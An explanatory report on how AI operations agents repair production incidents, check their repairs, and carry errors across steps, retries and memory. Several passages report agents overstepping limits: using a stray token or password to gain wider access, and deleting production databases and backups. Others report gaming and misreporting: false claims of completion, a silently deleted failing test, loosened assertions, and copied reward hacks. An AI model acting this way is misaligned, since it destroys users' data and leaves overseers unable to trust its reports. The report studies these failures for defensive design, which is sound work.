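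Some steps are unsafe to repeat. Suppose the agent sends a command to add two copies of the payment service and receives no reply. If the command worked and only the reply was lost, sending it again could leave the service with four extra copies. A command to run six copies in total is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Processing the failed payments again is more dangerous, because some may have gone through before the connection broke, and those customers would pay twice. The usual defence is to give each payment a unique identifier so that the receiving system can detect and ignore duplicates.

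Finally, some steps cannot be undone. The agent could clear the backlog behind the payment service by emptying the queue, which would improve response times at once but delete the orders. Even a restart erases the old process's memory, whose contents could have explained the leak.

Agents can delete the backups needed to undo a repair. Kaya and colleagues told agents that the database's disk was 95% full, a common cause of real alerts, and asked them to reduce usage immediately. Some agents dropped the backup copy of the orders table. Whether such a loss is permanent depends partly on the database. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, but several other databases don't. An agent that has learned from one system that deletions are recoverable could therefore make a serious mistake on another. If the order of steps is flexible, the agent should take the irreversible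 step only after the others have worked.

### Destructive changes in production

Three public accidents show several of these errors on real systems. Two happened during infrastructure work and one while a customer was building an application, but none involved an operations agent repairing an incident.

In February 2026, a coding agent was moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a state file listing what it manages. Kaya and colleagues recount that the agent ran Terraform's delete command with an out-of-date state file, which deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally. This was planned work, but an operations agent could make the same mistake by acting on an old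 record of which resources are in use.

The accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, came closer to a repair. In April 2026, a coding agent working on a staging task found that its credentials didn't match. It looked for a way around the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file, with far wider permissions than the task needed. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface to delay deletions.

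In explaining the cause, Ji and colleagues emphasize the instruction, which didn't enforce the limit to staging, while Kaya and colleagues emphasize the token. The token seems the more useful place to intervene, because nobody can write an instruction that anticipates every obstacle. Kaya and colleagues also have experimental evidence that agents will use credentials they come across. They left an administrator's password in an application table, and agents with restricted permissions read and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. The overall rate is low because few agents found the password. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it.

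The best-known case comes from ordinary coding work. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an application's production database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out the platform in what NDTV calls a 12-day experiment. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. He treated it as a failure to keep development and production apart, which Replit then began to do automatically. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports.

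The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverts.

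## Checking whether the repair worked

The Replit agent wrongly told its user that a rollback would fail. An operations agent can make the opposite mistake and declare an incident resolved when it isn't. This mistake is hard to catch because people stop looking at closed incidents.

"Resolved" can mean that the command succeeded, the alert cleared, the service recovered or the fault is gone. The table applies each meaning to the two repairs considered earlier for the payment incident, a restart and a rollback.

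| | Usual way to check | After a restart | After a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command succeeded | Return code or platform's reply | Yes, within seconds | Yes, within seconds |
| The alert cleared | The alert's own threshold | Yes, within minutes | Yes, within minutes |
| The service recovered | Customers' requests, queue lengths | Yes, for about six hours | Yes, once the queues drain |
| The fault is gone | Inspecting the release, or provoking the failure again | No | Yes |

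An agent that checks only the command and the alert gets the same answers in both columns.

### What common checks measure

A return code of zero means only that a program finished without reporting an error. Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026) point out in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* that listing files, searching for text and printing a message can all return zero.

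A success message from another system may not mean the repair worked either. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers disrupted ordinary web tasks, in one case by forging the website's success response. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an online order, received the forged response and said it was finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly all their disrupted runs complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Responses in a normal production system aren't forged, but they can indicate success before the work is done. For example, Kubernetes accepts a request to run a new release before any copy of that release has started.

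The command can also succeed in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but had pushed to a branch that the requested change didn't use. In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success, and in 56 of those the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one.

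A cleared alert is better evidence because it reflects the running system, but an agent can often clear one without repairing anything. ITBench, an older live benchmark for IT operations, counts a problem as mitigated when its alert clears. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that their Stratus agent, using GPT-4o, solved 9 of 18 ITBench repair problems, eight of them by restarting the failing copies one by one. The benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise the replacements, so the fault disappeared with the old copies. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on persistent faults such as wrong settings or defective hardware. Clark and colleagues say that a generic loop that restarts components until the alert clears can "solve" 8 of the 18 problems. That is a score of 44% without any diagnosis, close to Stratus's 50%.

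An alert may also clear for reasons unrelated to the repair. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, ran agents for 90 minutes on systems with about six faults active at a time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. Each fault also ended by itself after four to twelve minutes, so an agent could easily have been credited with a recovery it didn't cause. The benchmark therefore requires the agent to have acted on an affected service while the fault was active, and normally requires the fault's own symptom check to return to healthy and stay there. By this standard, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main runs. The fault rate was deliberately high and the runs used inexpensive models, so this result is weak evidence of how the strongest agents would perform under ordinary conditions.

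Checks on the service itself are stronger but can still miss unfinished work. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The systems passed 91.5% of the checks on whether they worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair was durable (for instance, whether it survived a restart), and 38.9% of those on cleanup. All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, so the last figure may not hold more widely. Gao and colleagues found that a common cause of failure was agents stopping at a visible sign of success.

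One task recreates an incident at a university computing centre. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity key didn't match the one registered with partner systems, so clients couldn't fetch data. Some agents saw that the registration was marked "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys. Others corrected the keys but cut off another server. Strong attempts fully restored the service but left the incident marked as open, which is a much safer error than closing it too early.

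Stratus combines three checks: whether the alert has cleared, whether user requests succeed, and whether components are running properly. Chen and colleagues describe each as weak by itself. Together they are a good indication of whether the service has recovered, but none tests for the fault directly. The repair check in SREGym does, which is possible because the experimenters know what they broke.

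An operator doesn't have that knowledge. Inspecting the setting that the agent changed confirms that the change is in place, but the agent may have changed the wrong setting if its diagnosis was wrong. Trying to reproduce the original failure is a more independent check. Zhang and colleagues do this for software bugs with a script that reproduces the reported problem. The script runs again after the agent edits a file, and the final verification step in the agent's plan can't be marked complete while the problem still appears. For the payment service, the equivalent would be to send heavy traffic to a test copy of the repaired release and see whether its memory fills.

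### Correct repairs that still failed

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena to test whether repairs hold. Its 20 tasks run on three applications: a workplace chat system (13 tasks), business-management software (six) and an online shop (one). Simulated users send traffic throughout. Ten models attempted each task three times at every available reasoning setting, making 3,000 trials of up to an hour each.

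A trial must pass two gates. For three minutes after the agent stops, the outcome gate measures successful requests, response times and errors under fresh traffic, and compares them with those of a healthy system. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. Fixed programs run all of these checks where the agent can't see them. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

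The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, while the two weakest models passed about 26%. The order at the top is uncertain because each configuration had only three attempts per task.

Agents often found the repair but still failed. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record, they applied every action in the reference repair. Only 966 of those trials (59%) passed, and the other 672 failed even though the whole repair had been in place at some point.

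In 340 of these trials, the agent failed only the outcome gate, because it stopped before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had left damage, such as a backlog or duplicate records, that someone had to clear before the service could return to normal. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, mostly because its own repair was unsafe. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far. Fu and colleagues do not account for the remaining three.

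The next table covers all 1,948 failures, including those where the agent never found the full repair. One trial can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Failed trials | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The fault or its damage was still present | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 | 39% |
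| The agent made a forbidden change | 448 | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps before declaring success | 317 | 16% |

Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault. In 595 trials on these tasks, the agent applied only part of the repair. Only 15 of those trials passed, but the agents declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595. Fixing one of two faults often makes a system look better, which may be why the agents stopped there.

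Agents that spent longer checking their repairs passed less often. When the repair was complete, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Some of this gap must be due to selection, since an agent that notices a remaining problem will keep working. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because the quicker agents also did better on 11 of the 12 tasks that allowed a comparison. Another likely reason is that some agents kept changing the system after completing the repair. Those agents passed 53% of the time, compared with 70% for agents that made no further changes.

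Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should verify a repair under load and not alter it. An operator could prevent alterations by withdrawing the agent's write access while it monitors the service. That would be wrong for a service with leftover damage, which needs another change, so the agent first has to determine whether the system is still recovering or is stuck. It should wait if the queue is shrinking and intervene if the queue stays the same length.

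More reasoning helped little. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, with an uncertainty range of −4.8 to +13.8 points for the change, while the average cost of a trial rose 2.3-fold. Muse Spark 1.3, which was not among the eight, improved clearly, from 23% to 42%. For most of the other models, reasoning more before declaring success apparently could not replace checking the service again.

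### How long to watch

Fu and colleagues also ran a stress test in which no repair could last, because a process outside the agent's reach reintroduced a database fault about once a second. One agent configuration reported in 11 of 17 attempts that the fault was resolved. Each time, a test write had happened to succeed just before the fault returned, and the agent wrongly concluded that the repair had worked. The outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. In 17 attempts at the normal version of the task, the same configuration repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time.

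Real faults usually recur more slowly, which makes them harder to catch. Suppose a fault recurs at random, every 30 minutes on average. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no trouble for *t* minutes is

$$P(\text{quiet for } t \mid \text{fault remains}) = e^{-t/30}$$

If a fault occurs at random, on average every 30 minutes, an agent that has fixed nothing will still see no failures for ten minutes 72% of the time, and for an hour 14% of the time. Watching for 90 minutes reduces that chance to just under 5%. The general rule is to watch for about three times the average gap between failures, or three days for a fault that appears about once a day.

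That 5% is the chance of a quiet period if the fault remains, which differs from the chance that the fault remains after a quiet period. The latter also depends on how often such repairs work. If 60% of them do, ten quiet minutes raise the probability that this one worked only to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.72} \approx 68\%$$

After 90 quiet minutes, the probability that the repair worked is about 97%. An agent with a poor repair record therefore needs to watch longer to reach the same confidence.

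The time a system has run without failing can be a misleading test of a repair if the fault depends on traffic. A defect that affects one request in 10,000 may take minutes to appear at noon and hours at night. The agent can count successful requests instead. If the defect were still there, the chance of 30,000 successes in a row would be just under 5%.

The calculation also assumes that failures arrive at random, which isn't true of the payment service. Its cache takes six hours to fill after a restart, so the first 90 minutes will be quiet whether or not the repair worked. The agent could watch for longer than six hours, but watching memory use would be better, because it should already be rising steadily after half an hour if the repair failed. The agent could also trigger the failure deliberately, as the safety gate does. Three minutes of traffic alone would have about a 90% chance of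 missing a fault that recurs every 30 minutes.

An agent that checks a repair too briefly can also mistake a good repair for a failed one. In one SRE-Marathon run, an agent correctly rolled back a service at minute 65, and the symptom check had recovered by minute 70. An agent that waited only two minutes might have undone the rollback.

The longer an agent watches a service after a repair, the more likely it is that someone else will change the service in the meantime. If somebody changes it every two hours on average, the chance of at least one change during a 90-minute watch is 53%. If the problem doesn't return, a colleague's change may be part of the reason. Leaving the incident open as "mitigated, under observation" takes little effort and at least records the doubt about whether the repair worked.

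### Who does the checking

The agent that made the repair is the most convenient checker because it already has the details of what it changed, but it is also the least independent because it tends to look for evidence that its own diagnosis predicts. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer through its screen, using the same 361 tasks for both. When the stronger agent reported a task done, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. But the weaker agent reported failure 142 times, and the stronger one never did. An operator who switches to a better model may therefore get more successful repairs but fewer warnings about failed ones.

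According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its safety reports, and OpenAI lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviours it finds in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. When several agents work on a repair, one agent's claim to have finished it could therefore enter the incident record unchecked.

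Clear instructions about what to check may help. The prompt in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) allows an agent to call an incident mitigated only after it has verified that components are ready, services can connect, and representative user transactions work from end to end. However, the agent itself still decides whether it has met this standard.

A natural next step is to have a second model check the repair. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than two in five undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so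 the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

Models are especially poor at catching the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, perhaps because of shared blind spots or a familiar style. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not reduce the set of false claims that both models accept.

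A simple calculation shows why a blind spot matters. Suppose each checker misses 20% of failed repairs. If two checkers erred independently, both would miss only 4%. Now suppose that 10% of failed repairs look fine to every model, and that each checker independently misses 11% of the rest. Each still misses about 20% alone, but together they miss

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.11^2 \approx 11\%$$

Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring this below 10%, and each retry gives a bad repair another chance to pass the checks.

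To measure a checker's blind spot, operators have to test it on real errors made by the repair agent it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker may be excellent at catching randomly planted errors and still miss those made by the model it is paired with. A team that upgrades its repair agent should also test the checker again. In the experiments of *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a fixed checker missed a larger share of errors as the model it checked improved, because the remaining errors were subtler.

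Model judges can also disagree widely over the same evidence. Fu and colleagues used four models to look for signs that agents had tried to game the benchmark instead of doing the task. On the 2,272 trials that all four judged, one model flagged 15% and another 68%.

Giving the checker different evidence may make it more independent than giving it a different model would. With only the repair agent's summary, it can do little more than judge whether the summary is plausible. Placing a test order in an online shop, for example, can reveal a failure that the repair agent never looked for.

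A fixed test can check whether a repair worked without using a model. The agent's explanation can't affect the result, and the test uses few enough resources to run continuously. But it covers only what its author thought to check. For example, a test order that pays by card won't detect that refunds have stopped working. The test is also useful only if the agent can't alter it.

In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026), a group of agents wrote, ran and repaired tests for a prototype of a large company's web application, producing 300 reports across ten families of test scenarios. When one navigation test kept failing after several repair attempts, an agent silently removed it from the suite and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. In another case, a test required a value to equal 5, and an agent rewrote it to accept almost any value other than zero. The study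 covers one prototype and doesn't report how often this happened, but the agents had a clear incentive to do it, because they had been asked for passing tests and nothing in the system recorded what each test was meant to check.

An operations agent could do the same by silencing an alert, raising its threshold, or removing a broken copy of a service from monitoring. Sometimes the alert is wrong, so a complete ban on such changes would be too strict. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test requires or which tests run, and the same rule would suit alerts. An agent that can change a service should have only read access to the monitoring used to judge its repairs.

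A weak check can also influence agents other than the one it first lets through. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was faulty and would fail correct code. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and agents could report the fault instead. Among agents that could not see teammates' work, 4 of 68 cheated, compared with 30 of 68 when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

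The agents also shared a record of one another's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected examples still showed later agents how to pass, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

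Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also mostly did not carry over when a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes. Nobody has shown the same spread among operations agents, but many of them consult a shared record of past incidents. If the record says a restart resolved a memory problem because the alert cleared, the next agent has both a method and a sign that the method is acceptable.

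Vaid suggests that a system label work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For incident repair, that would mean recording a restart as a mitigation, and calling a repair "resolved" only after it passes a check that the agent making the repair couldn't see or edit.

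## How errors carry over between steps, retries and incidents

A familiar calculation makes long jobs look hopeless for an imperfect agent. If a repair takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

This assumes that failures strike steps at random and that a single failed step ruins the repair. Neither is true of an operations agent.

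Failures cluster in hard incidents. Suppose nine incidents in ten are easy, with steps that succeed 99.5% of the time, and the tenth is hard, with steps that succeed 54.5% of the time. The average is still 95% per step, but the agent now completes

$$0.9 \times 0.995^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.545^{10} \approx 86\%$$

of its incidents. Agents also notice some of their own mistakes. If the agent in the first example corrects half of its errors before they do harm, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and ten steps succeed 78% of the time.

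It is hard to tell from overall success rates how errors build up within a job. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failing might be roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-day jobs would complete a quarter of its two-day jobs. Ord dropped the idea in 2026, after later fits suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing different tasks can't establish a decline either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve. Settling the question requires measuring the risk at successive stages of the same runs.

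### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

The live benchmark SREGym provides such rates, because each agent submits a diagnosis before it attempts a repair. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of failures correctly. It then repaired 83.6% of those and 54.1% of the ones it had misdiagnosed, for a total of

$$0.726 \times 0.836 + 0.274 \times 0.541 \approx 0.607 + 0.148 = 75.5\%$$

About a fifth of the agent's successful repairs, or 15 percentage points of its repair rate, came from runs in which it had submitted the wrong cause. If a wrong diagnosis always prevented a repair, its repair rate would have been only the first term, about 61%. Clark and colleagues report successful repairs after wrong diagnoses for every combination of agent and model. The last column here is the product of their rates.

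| Agent and model (no noise) | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis but repaired, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 54.1% | 15% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 34.6% | 10% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2% | 61.5% | 24% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 21.7% | 13% |

In some of these repairs, Clark and colleagues saw agents give up a wrong diagnosis when the failure persisted, then form a new hypothesis and try again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one, and inspected the system nearly four times as often. The extra attempts and inspections take time, and with noise the same agent often timed out. It then averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those runs fell to 44.3%.

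Agents also sometimes matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work, without understanding the failure. The self-sustaining overloads, for example, combine a bad application setting with a tight resource limit. Agents occasionally ended the overload by correcting the setting and restarting the affected services, without identifying both causes. If the limit stays in place, another disturbance could start the overload again.

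The published rates don't distinguish resilience from luck, and some of the "wrong" diagnoses probably fell just short of the pass mark. The gap between the two columns also doesn't measure how much a correct diagnosis helps, because failures that are hard to diagnose are often hard to repair. A lucky repair helps customers as much as a well-founded one, but the difference matters more to an operator, because luck with familiar symptoms is unlikely to extend to new kinds of failure and the incident record may now contain the wrong cause.

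### What retrying can achieve

If agents can recover from a bad start, allowing more attempts should help. It does, but the quality of the check limits how much.

Suppose each repair attempt works with probability *p*. The checker accepts a good repair with probability *s* and a bad one with probability *f*. One attempt then produces an accepted good repair with probability *ps* and an accepted bad one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. In all other cases the checker rejects the attempt and the agent tries again with the same odds. Since the odds never change, the share of accepted repairs that are good is the same after any number of attempts:

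$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With *p* = 0.6, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, this is 0.57/0.65, or about 88%. Further attempts change only how many incidents remain open.

| Attempts allowed | Correctly closed | Falsely closed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| 2 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| No limit | 88% | 12% | 0% |

Retrying therefore produces more good repairs and more false reports of success. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2024) describes this ceiling for programs checked by imperfect tests, and reports that the risks of repeated sampling can quickly outweigh the benefits when false acceptances cause harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves an exact formula that also covers attempts by several different models. A better checker raises the ceiling, which more attempts cannot do. If the checker accepted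 only 5% of bad repairs, about 97% of accepted repairs would be good.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every incident has the same *p*. If half of incidents have a *p* of 0.9 and half have 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but with unlimited retries the agent now closes only 82% of incidents correctly (98% of the easy half and 67% of the hard half). If the agent can't repair an incident at all, every repair the checker accepts is bad.

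Iyengar's data show that repeated attempts are far from independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older small model, solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten independent tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Models that check answers also share weaknesses. On a related benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight model judges.

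In operations, a failed repair also changes the system. Zhao and colleagues point out that actions alter the evidence available for later decisions. Suppose an agent restarts the payment service, customers still see errors, and the agent tries again. The restart has lowered memory use, so the current readings no longer include the strongest clue to the unlimited cache. A failed attempt might also help, for instance if a restart with no effect rules out a stuck process. The chance of success can therefore rise or fall between attempts. An agent that can undo a failed attempt before the next one comes closer to meeting the conditions of the formula.

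### Building on an unnoticed mistake

An agent whose repair is rejected at least learns that something is wrong. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when agents get no such warning. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent received each request in a new conversation, along with the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests checked every submission, but the agent never saw the results, and the next request followed whether or not the submission had passed.

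The ten models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. If failures were independent, 36% (0.95²⁰) of 20-request chains would be free of mistakes, close to the measured 39%. Agents also repaired some mistakes later, so on average 51% of the finished projects passed every test.

The calculation leaves out the effect of one mistake on later work. Across the ten models, agents failed an average of about 7% of requests when no earlier failure remained in the code. The rate rose to 12% with one remaining failure, 18% with two, and 26% with three or more. Some of this increase comes from clusters of hard requests. To control for that, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code at the same point in the project. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than on the agents' unchecked code. Once agent-written code had passed the hidden tests,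 agents built on it almost as successfully as on human code, so agent authorship was not in itself the problem.

Agents mostly stopped when their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Asking models to review finished code worked little better, since they judged it correctly only 53% of the time. When agents were told from outside only that verification had failed, and got one chance to fix the work, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Later requests on the repaired code failed no more often than on code that had been correct all along. But the extra repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke.

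Repeating a bare rejection helped less with each round. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 fixed about 30% of their mistakes in the first round and had fixed 54% to 59% after eight. If each round had independently fixed 30% of the remaining mistakes, the total after eight would have been 94%. Naming the failing tests once fixed about as many mistakes as three rounds of bare rejection. An operations check should therefore return what it found, such as the failed test order and its error, along with the verdict.

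False alarms did little harm in this setting. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of projects completed fell by at most 2 percentage points for two of the models, and about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the code working. An operations team can't count on the same result, because an unnecessary repair in production changes a service that customers are using.

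Production monitoring also gives operations agents a continuous outside check that these coding agents lacked. But monitoring catches only mistakes with visible symptoms. If a repair silently breaks the nightly backup, the service still looks healthy, and a later agent may delete data that it wrongly treats as recoverable.

In these experiments, mistakes carried over only through the code, because every request began a new conversation. Within a single conversation, a model also reads its own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a trivial task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Models made more errors when their history contained earlier ones, and larger models did too. Asking a model to check itself did not fully remove the effect, while showing it only its most recent turns helped. According to *Context Injection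 and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), letting the models reason before answering removed it. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so this effect may matter less for them on simple steps. Trimming the history is riskier in operations, where the agent needs to remember which changes it has made.

In longer tasks, agents can hold on to wrong beliefs even when the evidence contradicts them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. The error that led to the failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents saw or wrote contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

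The opening example comes from a simulated software company. An agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and spends the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Returning an agent to its own state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others it would have repeated a faulty plan or instruction. The sample included only failed runs, so it can't show how common successful recoveries are. A language model annotated the runs, and no humans checked its annotations for agreement. In 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, however, it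 placed the start of the error within one step of the point that human annotators had called decisive.

### Incidents that overlap

An unfinished repair can also take up time the agent needs for the next incident. SRE-Marathon, the 90-minute benchmark with about six faults active at once, creates this time pressure. New faults keep arriving, and agents keep their notes and any changes they have made.

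Tian and colleagues score each fault in three stages: grouping its alerts into an incident, locating the cause, and repairing it. A stage counts only if the earlier ones succeeded. The best of ten methods, which combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with a single call to the model Kimi K2.5 in each round, scored 41.3 out of 100. It grouped alerts correctly for 77.5% of faults and located the cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. The next-best method, a script that used no language model, scored 33.5.

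Agents often applied the wrong remedy to the right service. In one run, Claude Code identified a service that needed a rollback, but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It tried the rollback at minute 52, but the fault ended on its own at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect. Each failed attempt also left less time to repair other active faults.

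A simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls repaired 50% of faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full benchmark. Its success at grouping alerts fell much less, from 80% to 69%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of workload, because faults in the shorter runs stayed active until the end, which gave the agent more time.

Some methods left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. Four methods increased the number of failed or slow requests by 24% to 50% compared with a run without repairs when they used Kimi K2.5, but reduced it when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. The size of the harm is uncertain because each method ran only once on each application, and one agent's score on the online shop ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three schedules of faults. Still, any comparison of operations agents should include a run without repairs.

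### Wrong diagnoses in memory

An agent that saves what it learns from one incident can carry an error into later ones. OpsMem, a system for diagnosing failures, updates its long-term memory after each failure is resolved (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A coordinating agent summarises the diagnosis, other agents propose changes to the memory, and the coordinating agent filters their proposals. The same system therefore makes the diagnosis and decides what to remember about it.

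Saving only resolved incidents would still let wrong diagnoses into the records. In SREGym, about a fifth of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Unless the agent corrected its explanation during the repair, the record would show the wrong diagnosis leading to a successful repair, which makes the diagnosis look well supported.

Repetition can then make a wrong diagnosis look certain. Suppose two causes are equally likely at first and an agent's diagnosis is right 73% of the time. One diagnosis gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the cause it names. Five independent diagnoses that agree would give

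$$\left(\frac{0.73}{0.27}\right)^5 \approx 145 \text{ to } 1$$

But if an agent reached the first diagnosis by investigating and copied the other four from memory, the five records contain no more evidence than the first. The odds are still 2.7 to 1, so there is a 27% chance that all five are wrong. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs each record to list the evidence gathered during that incident and the earlier records the agent consulted.

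*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* provides direct evidence that memory can hurt operations agents. In its experiment, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 worked through the same sequence of 200 incidents, built from SREGym's faults, with each of four kinds of memory.

| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Past incidents, retrieved by similarity | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
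| Past incidents, chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| Tested playbooks | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

Letting the agent choose which of its own past incidents to consult halved its success rate. Once an early record seemed relevant, the agent focused on that record's explanation even when later evidence suggested a different cause. It also spent more and more time reading old cases. Given the success rate, many of those cases must have contained wrong diagnoses or failed repairs, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of cases that were correct and irrelevant.

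Playbooks worked better. In this system, a playbook contains instructions for recognising and repairing a fault, and the agent must confirm that the fault is present before following them. Playbooks cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%. Agents with playbooks also succeeded slightly more often than agents with no memory, but that difference may be due to chance.

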